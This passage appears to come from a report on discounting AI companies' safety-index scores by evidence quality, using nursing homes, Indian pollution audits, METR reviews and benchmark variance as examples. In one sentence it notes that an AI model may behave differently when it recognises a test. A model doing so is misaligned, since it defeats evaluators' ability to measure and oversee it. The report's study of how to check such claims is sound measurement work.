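This is simpler to apply than the five marks, but it adds little uncertainty. On a scale of 0 to 100, an unverified claim would add only 3 points of uncertainty to Lab A's 90. It also treats overstatement and understatement as equally likely, although managers are more likely to exaggerate. The order of the tiers is questionable too, since a chief executive's remarks to investors count as more certain than private information with supporting evidence. Barr also defines the two lowest tiers differently in other parts of the paper, so two raters could put the same source in different tiers.

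The index has a harsher rule for its management survey. Managers choose answers worth 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 points, and an answer worth 7 or 9 counts as only 5 unless they attach evidence. Lower answers count in full without evidence, so the rule treats admissions of weakness as more credible than self-praise. But applying it to Lab A would cut both the 90 for testing and the 80 for safeguards to 50, hiding any real difference between them.

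### Grading a claim about GPT-5.5

An AI safety rater could avoid the problem with averaging by setting the starting grade according to the type of check. Inference starts at very low, self-report at low, an AAL-1 check at moderate, and an AAL-2 check or better at high. The rater then lowers the grade by one level for each serious problem with the evaluator's independence, the directness of the evidence or its age. The rater raises it by one level if the statement is an admission, or if it is specific enough to disprove and a penalty applies. These steps are judgements, and nobody has yet tested them against known errors.

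If Lab B's outside checks were at AAL-1, and Lab A's claims about itself are too vague to disprove, the invented labs get these grades:

| Indicator | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | 90, low | 70, moderate |
| Safeguard strength | 80, low | 70, moderate |
| Whistleblower protection | 70, very low | 70, low |

According to OpenAI's survey answers, its GPT-5.5 system card describes outside evaluations of the model's cyber capabilities by Irregular, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose a rater wants to apply the same steps to this claim and use it for an indicator of whether outsiders tested the model before release.

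| Property | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Producer | OpenAI wrote the card and has the final say over its contents |
| Checker | Three named bodies; OpenAI shows evaluators its summaries of their work so that they can correct errors |
| Access | Early versions and final release candidates; the UK institute also saw non-public details of the safeguards |
| Payment | No financial ties to CAISI or the UK institute; Irregular is missing from that list |
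| Directness | The claim is about outside testing, which is what the indicator measures |
| Age | The tests cover GPT-5.5 and no later model |
| Penalty | SB 53 probably applies, because large cyberattacks are among the catastrophic risks it covers |

The access fits AAL-1, so the grade starts at moderate. Irregular's possible financial tie isn't a serious problem here, because two government bodies could easily deny a test that never took place. The claim is also specific, and OpenAI could face a fine if it were false, so the grade rises to high as long as the rater is scoring GPT-5.5.

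The grade would be low if the rater instead used the card as evidence that GPT-5.5 can't help with a serious cyberattack. It would again start at moderate, but it would fall because OpenAI controls how the card presents the results. The threat of a fine wouldn't bring it back up, because OpenAI could report honestly on a test that had missed a dangerous capability.

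## How accurate self-reports and outside checks turn out to be

To discount Lab A's 90 for capability testing, a rater needs to know how much unchecked claims usually differ from the truth. Estimating this requires cases where someone made a claim and someone else then measured the same thing more reliably. Researchers have found many thousands of these cases in American nursing homes and hundreds in Indian factories, but AI companies have so far provided only a few.

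### Nursing homes that count their own accidents

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Like a composite safety score, the rating combines self-reports with outside checks. Between 2009 and 2013, certified inspectors visited each home, but the homes themselves reported their staffing and their quality measures, such as how many residents had serious falls. CMS started with the home's inspection rating, then added a star for each self-reported part that earned five stars and subtracted a star for each that earned one. A home with three stars for inspection could therefore reach five overall because of the figures it reported itself.

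Nursing homes had a good financial reason to seek higher ratings. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, calculated that three-star homes in California made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while five-star homes made $16.88.

Researchers can check the homes' reports against hospital bills. When a resident breaks a hip in a fall and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The nursing home must separately record the fall in an assessment sent to CMS. Prachi Sanghavi and other researchers at the University of Chicago compared the two records in a study published at the end of 2019. According to McKnight's, a trade publication, they found 150,828 falls with major injuries in bills from 2011 to 2015, and the homes had reported only 57.5% of them. UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting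 in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* gives reporting rates of 62.9% for long-term residents and 47.1% for short stays.

Later studies found much the same. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, found that 13,179 homes had reported 60.0% of serious falls among long-term residents. They also found that homes had reported 67.7% of severe pressure ulcers. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, found that homes had reported 57% of such falls.

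Homes differ widely around these averages. Sanghavi and Chen's data let us compare the homes that reported the fewest falls with those that reported the most. The other 39% of homes were in between.

| | Homes that reported under half of their falls | Homes that reported at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all homes | 31% | 30% |
| Falls reported | 33% | 94% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
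| Serious-fall rate on the public website | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Inspection stars | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Quality stars, largely self-reported | 3.69 | 3.52 |

Hospitals treated residents of both groups for serious falls at about the same rate, but the homes that left out most of their falls looked safer on the website. HHS OIG also found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. Correcting every home by the average wouldn't fix the ranking, just as it wouldn't have fixed mortgage borrowers' incomes. Dividing both published rates by 0.6 gives 4.4% and 6.2%, so the homes that report least still look safest.

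In states where nursing homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers. Sanghavi and Chen compared state averages, so individual homes may not follow this pattern. The finding is still a reason not to trust everything a company says just because one of its claims checked out.

Some homes may have concealed falls and others may just have filled in forms badly, and the hospital bills don't show which. For someone choosing a home, the published rate is equally wrong in both cases.

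### Why another study found only 6%

Han and colleagues estimated the share of homes that had inflated their ratings. They first compared self-reported stars with inspection stars at 1,219 homes in California. The correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. But a low correlation doesn't prove exaggeration, since staffing levels and inspections measure different things.

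They then compared complaints among homes with five stars overall. Those with three inspection stars averaged 4.1 complaints, compared with 2.4 for those with five. Homes with three inspection stars had similar numbers of complaints whatever their overall rating, which suggests that the extra stars from self-reported improvements meant little. But the test has two weaknesses. CMS had already used some of the complaints in its inspection ratings, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. The comparison also used raw counts, and bigger homes usually get more complaints.

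To estimate how many homes had inflated their ratings, the team built a statistical model from 1,345 yearly records that showed no sign of inflation. The model flagged a home if its actual rating was above the model's plausible range. It flagged 184 of the other 3,033 records (6.1%), or 379 (12.5%) with a looser margin. The study was later published in a journal as *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), and Chief Healthcare Executive reported its range as 6% to 8.5% of homes.

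The 6% and 43% figures can both be right, because a home could leave out half of its falls and still have a plausible overall rating, so the model would not detect the omission. The comparison with hospital bills is more useful for setting a discount because it checks the same event in two records. A rater who only looks for suspiciously good scores will find the largest exaggerations but underestimate the rest.

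### Auditors who work for the polluter

Outside audits are one possible remedy for self-reports this unreliable. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

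But the plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one group under the usual system. For the other, they made four changes over two years:

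- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

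Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, while the colleges found only 19% in that band.

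The results for all pollutants together were less extreme, but still poor.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Passing readings that were correct, at most | 66% | 92% |

The reforms therefore cut false passes by about 80%. The reduction was about two thirds after the researchers adjusted for the roughly 30% of plants that hadn't submitted an audit in a given year. The last row of the table divides the re-check figure by the auditors' figure. The result is a maximum because auditors may also have failed some readings that were within the limit.

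Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the reformed one. Raters therefore need to know the terms of an evaluator's contract as well as its name and reputation. Average pollution from plants in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

Plants running cleaner on audit days can't explain most of the gap, though some may have done so because they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges would re-check. Plants under the reformed system also knew their audit dates, and their gap nearly disappeared.

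The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. For example, higher pay without re-checks would still allow bribes. An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers has one part of this arrangement, but usually nobody re-checks a random sample of its results or pays it for accuracy.

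### What outsiders have found at AI companies

METR's work at Anthropic is the most thorough comparison of an AI company's claim with outside evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. It interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

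METR estimated that the models' benchmark scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

It is hard to tell from this how far off Anthropic's August risk report was, if at all. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, which fits the public claim that AI's speed-up was below a factor of 2. METR's 1.9 is also consistent with that claim. It covers acceleration from all causes, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, which on a simple reading would make AI's contribution a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). But METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below 2. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations,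 and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. There were problems with the sample and the wording of the questions, and METR's previous research had shown that people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

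METR's best-known evidence that self-reports can be wrong comes from an experiment with software developers in early 2025. AI tools made the developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, and they had no reason to lie. METR (2026) tried to update the result, but it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It calls its new data very weak evidence of how much the speedup has changed. Still, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, so an estimate of how wrong people are about AI can go out of date within a year.

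Companies can also be wrong about their own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous material, and retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A fine for false statements would not have prevented this error, because the company hadn't noticed the gap. An outsider who tested the filter might have found it.

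Raters can sometimes compare a company's promise with its conduct without measuring anything, as with xAI's missing system card for Grok 4. But counting such cases wouldn't show how often companies break their word. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them, so a count would make companies with specific promises look worse than companies that promised almost nothing.

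Outside checks of AI models can also depend on self-report. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That was a sensible use of inside information, but a wrong answer from OpenAI could have weakened the outside check as well. In such a case, a rater shouldn't count the company's account and the evaluator's report as independent evidence.

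### Independent tests have errors too

Hospital bills and repeat pollution measurements are good standards for checking reports because people largely agree on what counts as a broken hip or a milligram of soot. AI evaluators have no equally clear way to decide whether an answer is unsafe.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* tested how much this matters. Its researchers split each of five safety benchmarks into a set of questions and a scorer, meaning the AI judge and the grading rules that decide whether an answer is unsafe. Each of 13 open models answered every question once, and all five scorers graded every answer.

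The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of answers to its own questions as unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe. The scorers disagreed about cases such as a refusal that still explains the topic, or a general account of how a data breach works, with no instructions.

The share of unsafe answers typically varied with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the researchers changed the scorer and 9.9 points when they changed the questions. They consider the difference between the two suggestive rather than conclusive because there were so few models. If Lab A and Lab B used different benchmarks, either amount of variation is large enough to matter for Lab A's 10-point lead.

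Rankings were more stable than scores, at least at the top and bottom. The safest model stayed in the top three places under every combination, but a finance model in the middle of the ranking moved across nine of the 13 places. Benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but much less similarly on privacy, where the average was 0.29. A rater could reasonably trust one benchmark's ranking on fraud but would want several on privacy.

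The models included small systems and versions altered to stop them refusing requests, so the exact figures may not apply to the latest commercial models. The problem would remain, because any company or evaluator has to choose a scorer. A company can mislead readers by trying several scorers on the same answers and publishing the most flattering result.

Scores also vary when the same test is repeated. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, had one AI model question another about Norwegian safety and legal scenarios while a third graded the conversation from 0 to 100. For models with normal safeguards, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. With nine runs the gap was only 0.9 points, but this understates the error because the ten-run average includes those same runs.

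The choice of questioner and grader also affected the scores. The smallest grader rated 44% of the severe failures as minor or acceptable, compared with about 10% for the larger ones. If the same strict grader assesses both labs, much of its strictness cancels out when a rater compares them. A different questioner can change the comparison, because it may bring out failures in one model that it doesn't find in another. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader and questioner with the score.

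A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, much as a factory can run its filters on audit day.

### Turning errors into a reliability factor

A reliability factor, *r*, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses an evidence grade in a formula. For random error, a rater can calculate it as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

*r* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

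The 8.3-point gap that Gautam and colleagues found corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points between runs. If models' true safety scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, one test run would give *r* = 15² / (15² + 10²) = 0.69. Averaging four runs would halve the error and raise *r* to 0.90. These values account only for variation between runs, so they would be too high if the scorer misjudged some models more than others.

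A value for self-reports or audits is much harder to find. The 66% from Gujarat depends on how many plants were breaking the rules, so it can't simply be reused as a reliability factor. Under the usual system, at least 65% of readings over the limit reached the regulator as passes. If only 10% of readings had been over the limit, 93% of the passes from equally dishonest auditors would have been correct.

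The share of bad results that never reached the regulator is easier to compare across settings.

| Who reported | Bad results that the regulator didn't see |
|---|---|
| Nursing homes, on their own residents' serious falls | 43% |
| Gujarat auditors whom the plants chose and paid | At least 65% |
| Gujarat auditors under the reformed system | At least 14% |

The auditors under the usual system did worse than the nursing homes did with no auditor. A fall that puts someone in hospital is harder to hide than a pollution reading, so this doesn't mean such audits are generally worse than self-reports. But it undermines the assumption that any outside check deserves a higher *r*. The Gujarat experiment gives much stronger support for raising *r* when the company can't choose the checker and someone re-checks the checker's work.

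Raters can't apply any of these percentages directly to AI companies. Nursing homes and factories report standard quantities to a regulator, while AI companies mostly choose what to measure and how to describe it. AI companies may exaggerate less because researchers and journalists examine their claims closely, or more because outsiders have little to compare those claims with. METR's work at Anthropic doesn't show which is true, because it covers only one company, which agreed to let outsiders in. Setting *r* at 0.5 for self-reports is a reasonable guess, but a rater who does so should also show the ranking at 0.3 and 0.7.

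Raters could replace the guess with data by re-checking a random sample of scores, as was done in Gujarat. The Future of Life Institute's index scores nine companies on 37 indicators, which makes 333 scores, so a random fifth would be about 67. If companies' exaggerations were independent and had a standard deviation of 15 points, 67 re-checks would estimate the average exaggeration with a standard error of about 1.8 points. Exaggerations within one company are probably related, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Companies would also have to give the checkers access, and the ones that refused might be those whose claims most needed checking.

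## Formulas for discounting a score, compared on one example

A rater can use a reliability factor, *r*, to lower a score, to reduce the score's weight, or to pull the score towards a default value. Some discounting rules don't use *r* at all. The choice of rule affects which of Lab A and Lab B ranks higher.

Suppose *r* is 1.0 for verified evidence, 0.7 for self-report and 0.5 for inference. These values are illustrative, and 1.0 is generous even for a good outside check.

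| Indicator | Lab A | *r* | Lab B | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | 90 | 0.7 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Safeguard strength | 80 | 0.7 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Whistleblower protection | 70 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.7 |

The rules give these results:

| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | What the rater assumes where evidence is weak or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80 | 70 | The evidence is right |
| Multiply each score by *r* | 51.3 | 63 | The unsupported part of a score is worth zero |
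| Use *r* as a weight | 81.1 | 70 | The lab is about as good there as on its better-supported indicators |
| Shrink towards 40 | 66 | 67 | The lab resembles a typical company, which would score 40 |
| Shrink towards 50 | 69.7 | 68 | The lab resembles a typical company, which would score 50 |
| Subtract 10 from self-reports | 73.3 | 66.7 | Every company exaggerates by 10 points, and inferences are right on average |
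| Shafer's discounting | 51.3 to 88 | 63 to 73 | The truth could be anything from 0 to 100 |
| Ranges set by type of evidence | 58.3 to 91.7 | 60 to 75 | The truth lies somewhere within the range |

### Multiplying each score by *r*

The simplest rule is to multiply each score by its reliability factor and average the results.

- Lab A: (0.7 × 90 + 0.7 × 80 + 0.5 × 70) / 3 = (63 + 56 + 35) / 3 = 51.3
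- Lab B: (1.0 × 70 + 1.0 × 70 + 0.7 × 70) / 3 = (70 + 70 + 49) / 3 = 63

Lab B now leads by almost 12 points. This rule might suit a licensing authority that gives credit only for what applicants have demonstrated. It's much too harsh as an estimate of how safe a lab is, because a lab with perfect safety and no outside checks couldn't score above 70.

The result also depends on whether the scale measures safety or danger. Suppose the rater scores danger, so that Lab A's 90, 80 and 70 become 10, 20 and 30, and each of Lab B's scores becomes 30. Multiplying by the same factors gives Lab A an average danger of (7 + 14 + 15) / 3 = 12 and Lab B (30 + 30 + 21) / 3 = 27. Converted back to safety scores, these are 88 and 73. Lab A now leads by 15 points, and the discount has raised its score because its evidence is weak. A rater should therefore use this rule only after deciding that missing evidence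 ought to count as the worst possible result.

### Using *r* as a weight

A rater can instead leave the scores unchanged and give less weight to the ones with weak evidence. The weights have to add up to one, so the rater divides each reliability factor by the sum of all the factors.

- Lab A: (63 + 56 + 35) / (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 154 / 1.9 = 81.1
- Lab B: (70 + 70 + 49) / (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7) = 189 / 2.7 = 70

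Lab A has the weaker evidence on every indicator, yet its composite score rises by a point. This happens because its lowest score, for whistleblower protection, has the weakest evidence, so the weight of that score falls from 33% to 26%. If all three of Lab A's indicator scores were self-reports, its composite score would stay at 80.

Weights based on reliability work much better for combining several measurements of the same thing, as in an ordinary meta-analysis. The standard method, inverse-variance weighting, gives each measurement a weight of one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose an outsider scored Lab A's capability testing at 70, with a typical error of 5 points, and the lab scored it at 90, with a typical error of 15. The outside score gets a weight of 1/5² = 1/25 and the self-report gets 1/15² = 1/225, a ratio of nine to one, so the combined score is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 ×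 90 = 72.

### Shrinking towards a default

Shrinkage keeps each indicator's weight but pulls a weakly supported score towards a default value, *m*, which is the score the rater would expect before seeing any evidence about this company.

adjusted score = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × *m*

With a default of 40, the steps are:

| Indicator | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75 | 70 |
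| Safeguard strength | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 | 70 |
| Whistleblower protection | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 | 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61 |
| Mean | 66 | 67 |

With a default of 50, Lab A's scores become 78, 71 and 60, with a mean of 69.7, and Lab B's become 70, 70 and 64, with a mean of 68. For any default *m*, Lab A's composite is 51.33 + 0.3667*m* and Lab B's is 63 + 0.1*m*. The two are equal at *m* = 43.75, with Lab B ahead below that value and Lab A ahead above it. Multiplying by *r* is the special case where the default is zero.

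The formula comes from educational testing. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) attributes it to a 1947 textbook by the statistician Truman Kelley. Kelley's default is the average score of the group that took the test. If the average is 60 and the test has a reliability of 0.7, a pupil who scores 90 gets an estimate of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81. If the reliability were zero, every pupil would get an estimate of 60.

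The pupil loses nine points because very high scores are usually partly due to luck. Adjusting for this makes the estimates more accurate overall. In the earlier example of repeated model tests, where *r* was 0.69, shrinkage would reduce the typical error from 10 points to about 8.3.

But a more accurate set of scores can still be unfair to individuals. Brennan points out that the adjusted scores are biased, tending to be too low for people who scored above the average and too high for people who scored below it. An outstanding lab that reports its results honestly would get a lower score than it deserves until someone checked those results.

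A person also has a separate estimate for each group they belong to. Shrinking all pupils' scores on one test towards the same average keeps the pupils in the same order, but if boys and girls each have their own average, the order will probably change. Someone rating AI labs would face this problem when choosing which companies to compare a lab with. Suppose the default is 50 for companies with a published safety framework and 40 for those without. Lab A leads by 69.7 to 67 if only it has a framework, and Lab B leads by 68 to 66 if only it has one.

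### What hospital ratings show about the default

American hospital ratings provide a practical test of shrinkage. The Leapfrog Group, a coalition of private healthcare payers, asks hospitals how often they perform certain operations and how many of the patients die. A hospital that performs an operation only a few times a year can have a terrible or perfect record by chance.

Dimick, Birkmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *Composite Measures for Predicting Hospital Mortality with Surgery*, shrank each hospital's death rate towards the rate they would expect from the number of operations it performed. They calculated the weight on the observed rate as the variation between hospitals divided by that variation plus the random error at the hospital in question. This is how their formula works for two hospitals that repair aneurysms of the aorta, the body's main artery:

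| | 40 operations, 4 deaths | 10 operations, no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 10% | 0% |
| Weight on the observed rate | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Rate expected from the number of operations | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Adjusted rate | 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2.5% = 4.75% | 0.15 × 0% + 0.85 × 5.0% = 4.25% |

The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to half a point because the smaller hospital's perfect record covers only ten operations, too few to show much.

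Dimick and colleagues then tested the method by ranking hospitals using Medicare records from 2000 and 2001 and looking at death rates over the next two years. For all six operations, the adjusted rates separated good hospitals from bad ones better than either the raw death rate or the number of operations did. The odds of dying after pancreatic surgery were about 4.5 times as high in the worst-ranked quarter of hospitals as in the best-ranked quarter, and the odds after heart bypass surgery were 1.7 times as high.

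This is strong evidence that shrinkage can correct for luck, but not that it can correct for dishonesty, because the researchers took the deaths from Medicare records rather than the hospitals' own reports. If a hospital reported only half of its deaths, the formula would adjust the false rate for sample size and still make the hospital look better than it is.

The choice of default was more controversial in Hospital Compare, Medicare's public rating system. Its model pulled the death rates of hospitals with few patients towards the national average, so these hospitals looked close to average. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) asks, "Is this a discovery or an assumption?" Earlier research had usually found higher death rates at such hospitals. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (2010), Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded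 that the model understated how poorly these hospitals typically performed, and recommended including the number of patients in the model. Dimick and colleagues did this when they used defaults of 5.0% for the small hospital and 2.5% for the large one.

An AI rater who shrinks every lab's score towards the industry average could make the same mistake. Labs that refuse outside checks may be worse than average, which would make the average too generous a default. They may also be small labs that can't afford an audit or have little to hide. Without data on this, a rater who chooses a default of 40 or 50 is nearly choosing which of Lab A and Lab B ranks higher, and should publish the default at which their order changes, 43.75.

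### How the World Bank combines weighting and shrinkage

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate more than 200 economies on six aspects of governance, such as the rule of law and control of corruption. They draw on 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and assessments by experts. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe the current method, which uses inverse-variance weights with one important change:

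weight of a source = (1 / its error variance) / (1 + the sum of 1 / error variance for all available sources)

The extra 1 in the denominator comes from the model's assumption that true governance has a variance of 1 across countries. Because of it, the weights add up to less than one, and the remaining weight goes to the global average for that year.

Suppose a country has one source with an error variance of 0.25 and another with an error variance of 1. Their precisions, 1 divided by the error variance, are 4 and 1. The sources get weights of 4/6 and 1/6, which leaves 1/6 for the global average. If the country has only the less accurate source, that source and the global average each get a weight of 1/2. Kelley's formula gives the same weights, since *r* = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

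So a country whose evidence is all equally weak can't keep a very high score, the way Lab A could when the weights had to add up to one. Its estimate also has a wider margin of error. In the example, losing the better source increases the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.71.

The weights made little difference in practice. When the World Bank team weighted every source equally, the results for 2024 had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the official ones on all six aspects. An AI rater can't assume its weights will matter as little. A correlation across 200 economies can be very high even if many neighbours in the ranking change places, and when there are only nine companies, people pay attention to each place.

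The model also depends on the sources containing different mistakes. What the sources have in common counts as signal and the rest as error, so a shared mistake would look like accuracy. Since AI scorecards draw on one another, a rater who estimated reliability from their agreement could end up giving the most weight to the most widely repeated company claim.

The World Bank excludes data produced by a single national government instead of discounting it, and removed two sources for this reason in the 2025 revision. AI raters depend too heavily on company documents to exclude them. The Bank also doesn't combine the six aspects of governance into an overall score, which it considers too broad to interpret meaningfully. Its weights therefore apply only to sources that describe the same aspect.

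### Subtracting expected exaggeration

Shrinkage assumes that a high score is partly due to luck. If companies exaggerate their scores, a rater can instead estimate the exaggeration and subtract it, as in bias-adjusted meta-analysis. For example, if self-reports are 10 points too high on average, the rater would subtract 10 points from each self-reported score.

- Lab A: (80 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 73.3
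- Lab B: (70 + 70 + 60) / 3 = 66.7

Lab A keeps most of its lead because Lab B also has one self-report. The rule does not change Lab A's inferred 70, so a rater who uses it assumes that inferences are as likely to be too low as too high. That assumption would be wrong if the rater inferred the 70 from Lab A's general reputation and Lab A built that reputation on exaggerated claims.

A rater can also subtract the bias first and then shrink the result toward a default. With a default of 50, Lab A's scores become 71, 64 and 60, with a mean of 65. Lab B's become 70, 70 and 57, with a mean of 65.7. Lab B is now ahead, although Lab A led when the rater only subtracted the bias and when the rater only shrank the scores toward 50.

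This combination is sound only if *r* covers random error alone. If the rater chose 0.7 because companies tend to exaggerate, subtracting another 10 points would correct for that exaggeration twice.

### Leaving the unknown part unknown

The rules so far all produce a single number, so the rater has to assume something about what the evidence doesn't show. In a 1976 book, the statistician Glenn Shafer proposed a theory of evidence whose discounting rule avoids this by leaving some belief unassigned. Suppose a system card claims that a lab's safeguards block a certain attack. A rater who trusted the card completely would have a belief of 0.9 that the claim is true and 0.1 that it is false. With *r* = 0.7, the rater multiplies each belief by 0.7 and leaves the remaining 0.3 as "unknown".

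| | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust in the card | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After discounting | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

The belief that the safeguards fail also goes down. This formula therefore avoids a problem with multiplying a safety score by *r*, which turns weak evidence of good safeguards into evidence of bad ones.

To apply this to a score, the rater can let the unknown part take any value from 0 to 100. Lab A's 90 for testing then becomes a range from 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 = 63 to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 = 93. Averaging the low ends and the high ends separately across all three indicators gives a range of 51.3 to 88 for Lab A and 63 to 73 for Lab B. Multiplying safety scores by *r* gives the low ends, and multiplying danger scores by *r* gives the high ends. Shrinkage gives a point within the range that depends on the default.

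The meaning of *r* differs between methods. In Kelley's formula, it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023), which applies Shafer's rule to medical images, defines it as the degree of belief that a source is reliable. *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) treats reliability as an objective property of the source, its ability to give a correct assessment. An *r* of 0.7 calculated from repeated tests therefore doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that a company is telling the truth.

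People often guess these factors. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010) works through an invented bomb threat with factors of 0.9 for prior information, 0.75 for each of two sources and 0.25 for another. It describes these values as approximate, chosen to reflect very good, good and low confidence respectively.

Errors in such guesses matter more when a rater combines sources. If two independent sources support a claim and each has *r* = 0.7, the standard rule for combining them leaves 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 unknown and gives a belief of 0.91 that the claim is true. But if the second source only repeats the first, the belief should stay at 0.7.

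A rater who finds a range from 0 to 100 unrealistically wide can instead set a range for each type of evidence. Suppose a verified score could be wrong by 5 points either way and an inferred score by 25. A self-reported score could be up to 20 points too high but only 5 too low, because companies have more reason to exaggerate their scores than to understate them.

| Indicator | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
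| Capability testing | 70 to 95 | 65 to 75 |
| Safeguard strength | 60 to 85 | 65 to 75 |
| Whistleblower protection | 45 to 95 | 50 to 75 |
| Mean | 58.3 to 91.7 | 60 to 75 |

Lab B's whole range falls inside Lab A's, but Lab A is truly better in about 87% of cases if every value in each range is equally likely and the errors are independent. The figure would be somewhat lower if Lab A's two self-reports tended to be wrong together, which is likely since the same company wrote both. A regulator worried about the worst case might still prefer Lab B, whose lowest plausible score is slightly higher.

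Some indices already publish a range beside an undiscounted score. According to Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note*, the 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index is a plain average of at least three sources per country, with a confidence interval that reflects how much the sources differ. Such an interval works less well for AI companies, because scorecards that share a source would give a narrow interval even if that source were wrong.

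### Whether discounting favours what is easy to measure

The OECD handbook warns that giving more weight to better data can favour easy-to-measure indicators over hard ones. Much of what matters for AI safety is hard to see from outside, including whether employees feel able to report a problem.

If every company's testing and safeguards are verified but whistleblower protection has to be inferred, using reliability factors of 1, 1 and 0.5 as weights cuts whistleblower protection from 33% of the composite to 20%. A company with scores of 80, 80 and 20 would then get 68 instead of 60. Its score rises because its weakest area is the one outsiders can't see well, so it has little reason to let them see more.

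Shrinkage seems to avoid this problem because whistleblower protection keeps a third of the weight, but it also makes companies look more alike on that indicator. Suppose two companies differ only in their inferred whistleblower protection scores, which are 80 and 20.

| Rule | Effect of the 60-point difference on the composite |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 20 points |
| *r* as a weight | 12 points |
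| Shrinkage | 10 points |

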